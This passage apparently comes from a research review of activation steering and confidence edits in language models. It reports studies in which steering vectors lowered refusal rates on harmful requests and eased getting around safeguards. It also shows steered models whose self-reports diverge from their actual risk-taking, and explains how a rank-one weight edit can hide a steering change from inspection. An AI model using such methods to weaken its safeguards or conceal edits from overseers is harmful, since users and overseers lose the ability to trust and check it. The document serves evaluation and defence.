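The first vector alone produces A and the second produces B, but together they produce C. Changing a vector's length can also change the response. If the scores at strength $\alpha$ are 2 for A, $\alpha$ for B and $2\alpha - 5$ for C, the model picks A below a strength of 2, B between 2 and 5, and C above 5. This example doesn't explain Hewitt's experiments, because those tasks concern whole texts rather than three fixed responses, but it shows that the experiments needn't rule out linear representations. Either way, knowing what each vector does alone isn't enough to predict what they do together.

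The main objection is that Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to have these effects. A difference between average activations, like the one in ITI, might be more natural and behave better. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. That is a fair demand, but the experiments show only that such vectors exist, not how often an ordinary steering vector changes its effect with length.

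In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, built with established methods, and broke them down into sparse-autoencoder features. If a vector encodes its concept, the feature for that concept should be prominent, but it was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The test depends on the autoencoder having a correctly labelled feature for each concept, so missing or mislabelled features may explain part of the failure.

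The main defence of linear methods is that they often work. Hewitt accepts this, and also accepts that some directions may really be linear. Feed-forward neurons provide further evidence of useful linear structure. Each one adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that these fixed vectors steer about as well as trained methods.

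This is a reason to measure what a confidence edit does rather than trust its label. Miao and Ungar measured the model's stated confidence at many steering strengths before choosing one, which guards against a vector whose effect changes as it is scaled. Anyone combining ITI with a confidence vector would have to test them together, even if each works well alone.

### What a model reports and what it does

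An edit can also change what a model says about itself without changing how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To measure behaviour, they had the models play two games, one with cards and one with a balloon, in which a player gains more by continuing but may lose everything. To measure self-report, they gave the models a general personality questionnaire and another about risky activities, in separate sessions from the games but with the same vector added.

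Kocielnik and colleagues built the vectors in nine ways. Some came from instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game, some from the model's own choices in a game, and some from descriptions of a risk-taking person. Effects in the table are in units of the standard deviation of random vectors' effects, and the researchers counted only effects that exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effects on behaviour that count | Median effect on behaviour | Effects on self-report that count | Median effect on self-report |
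|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | – | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 to 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't change how they played, while vectors from the models' choices changed their play but not their self-descriptions. Stronger steering didn't change this pattern. Only vectors from the game instructions affected both, and much of their effect on behaviour came from superficial cues such as a preference for larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these vectors that matched twelve such cues, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

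They also combined a vector that changes behaviour with one that changes self-report. When they reversed the sign of the second vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model can report more caution while taking more risk.

The vectors derived from the models' own choices may not represent risk-taking in general. A vector from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may represent something closer to "turn over more cards". If behaviour in two very similar games doesn't share a direction, it is less surprising that behaviour in a game doesn't share one with answers to a questionnaire.

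By analogy, an edit that makes a model say "60%" instead of "90%" might not change its behaviour, such as how often it checks its work or declines questions. This is speculation, because the study covers only risk-taking. The direct evidence on confidence partly suggests otherwise, since steering confidence changed how often Gemma models declined questions or withdrew answers in Kumaran's studies.

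The source of the vector may explain part of the contrast. Kumaran and colleagues built their vector for declining from the model's own preferences between answering and declining, much like the own-choice vectors that changed behaviour in the games. Miao and Ungar built theirs from prompts that specified how confident the model should be, which is closer to the descriptions that changed only self-report. Adding Miao and Ungar's vector and counting how often the model declines would test this.

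### Ability, fluency and refusals

ITI roughly doubled Vicuna's perplexity on web text, and other methods have sometimes done more visible damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty with a method called StTP lowered its MMLU accuracy by 16 points, though steering toward compassion with the same method largely preserved the model's abilities. StTP uses a boundary to decide what to steer, and in this model neutral text fell on the dishonest side, so StTP steered harmless inputs too hard. Conditional methods such as MERA and PCHI could fail in the same way if their probes or thresholds don't suit a new kind of text.

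The drop in performance depends on the target behavior as well as the steering method. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters toward various styles and tested them on MMLU. Steering toward emotional and creative styles lowered scores severely. The drop was smaller in the larger model, so results from small models may not carry over unchanged to larger ones.

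Applying a vector to more tokens can also break a model's output. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that an existing method, at its best settings, made a model output fragments of web addresses on MMLU when the vector was applied to every token. Editing only the last token of the prompt avoided this.

The training examples used to build a steering vector also affect fluency. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared vectors for the same behaviour built from different selections of examples. At the highest strength, one selection produced the behaviour in 52% of outputs and broken text in 48%, while another produced the behaviour in 79% and no broken text. The two vectors differed far less at low strengths, so a test at a single low strength would have missed most of the difference.

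Tests of ability can miss the side effects of steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA by less than five points, but some of the same vectors made it easier to get around the models' safeguards. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering affected reasoning little and changed social behaviour and moral judgement most. In that study, steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but one form of it caused large changes on tests of implicit bias and political views in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

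Steering a model toward a harmless aim can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested one vector for compliance and another for JSON output, using harmful requests that were not designed to trick the model.

| Model | Refused, no edit | Refused, compliance vector | Refused, JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25% | 11% | 23% |
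| Gemma-7B-it | 85% | 53% | 70% |

Steering toward compliance weakens refusals, as expected, but the JSON vector lowered Gemma's refusal rate by 15 points too, although it is unrelated to safety. Darm and Riccardi reported in 2025 that editing attention heads can also weaken trained safeguards.

Confidence edits should also be tested on harmful requests. A vector that makes a model more likely to answer when it is unsure might also make it more likely to answer harmful requests, since it declines in both cases. This is a guess, because the confidence studies measured only how often models decline factual questions.

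### When the confidence itself misleads

The next three risks are mostly arguments, not measured effects of confidence edits on people who use them.

An edit can improve calibration on average while making it worse for some topics or users. Suppose that a model says it is 90% confident in every answer, and gets 90% of trivia questions and 70% of medical ones right. With equal numbers of each, its average accuracy is 80%, and its ECE is 10 points. An edit that lowers its confidence to 80% on every answer reduces the overall ECE to zero. But the model is still 10 points too confident about medicine, and is now 10 points too cautious about trivia, where it was perfectly calibrated before. Someone who asks only one kind of question would therefore still see a 10-point error. The same could happen across languages, since unedited models can already be much worse calibrated in African languages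 than in English.

Lowered confidence scores can also mislead users. Someone who sees 65% instead of 90% may assume that the model has found a reason to doubt that particular answer, even if the edit lowered confidence in every answer equally. Gated edits avoid this uniform shift, but they can cast doubt on right answers, as PCHI did for up to about one in nine of Qwen's confident right answers.

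Users may not know that a model has been edited. When someone stores an ITI vector as a bias, the model loads and runs normally, and its answers don't reveal the change. LLaMA models normally have no bias at that point, so comparing the file with the original would expose the edit, but few users would think to check. A temperature fitted to the unedited model may be wrong for the edited one. If a later user adds a second vector, Hewitt's experiment shows that the combination could do something that neither edit does alone.

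Edits to the weight matrices are harder to recognise. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra changed some feed-forward weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and made it much better at mathematics. The widely read post about this presented it as a new kind of programming. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit amounts to activation steering along a fixed direction. An edit of this kind turns a weight matrix $W$ into

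$$W' = W + v\,u^{\top}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W'x = Wx + (u \cdot x)\,v.$$

For every input $x$, the new matrix adds the vector $v$, scaled by $u \cdot x$, to the output. The matrix stays the same size, so the file contains no extra bias that would reveal the change.

### Checks before using an edit

A careful user could test most of these problems with a few hundred labelled questions and some ordinary text:

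1. Compare the edit with no edit, with random vectors of the same length and with temperature scaling. Use questions that played no part in choosing the heads, the direction or the strength.
2. Report accuracy and AUROC beside ECE. Count the right answers whose confidence fell and the wrong answers whose confidence rose.
3. Repeat the test for each topic, language and group of users that matters. With 100 answers per group and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so smaller gaps mean little.
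4. Try several strengths, and use the prompts that the finished system will use. Test any combination of edits as a new edit.
5. Measure ability and fluency. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends small versions of popular benchmarks and perplexity on high-quality text, and asks researchers to publish examples of failure.
6. Count refusals of harmful requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 79%, a user needs about 640 requests for each version of the model, or usually fewer if both versions get the same ones.
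7. Check whether the model's decisions change along with the number it states. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest measuring whether the directions that move reports and behaviour overlap, and whether an effect survives the removal of superficial cues.
8. Publish the vector, the place where it acts and its strength along with the model, and refit any temperature after each change.
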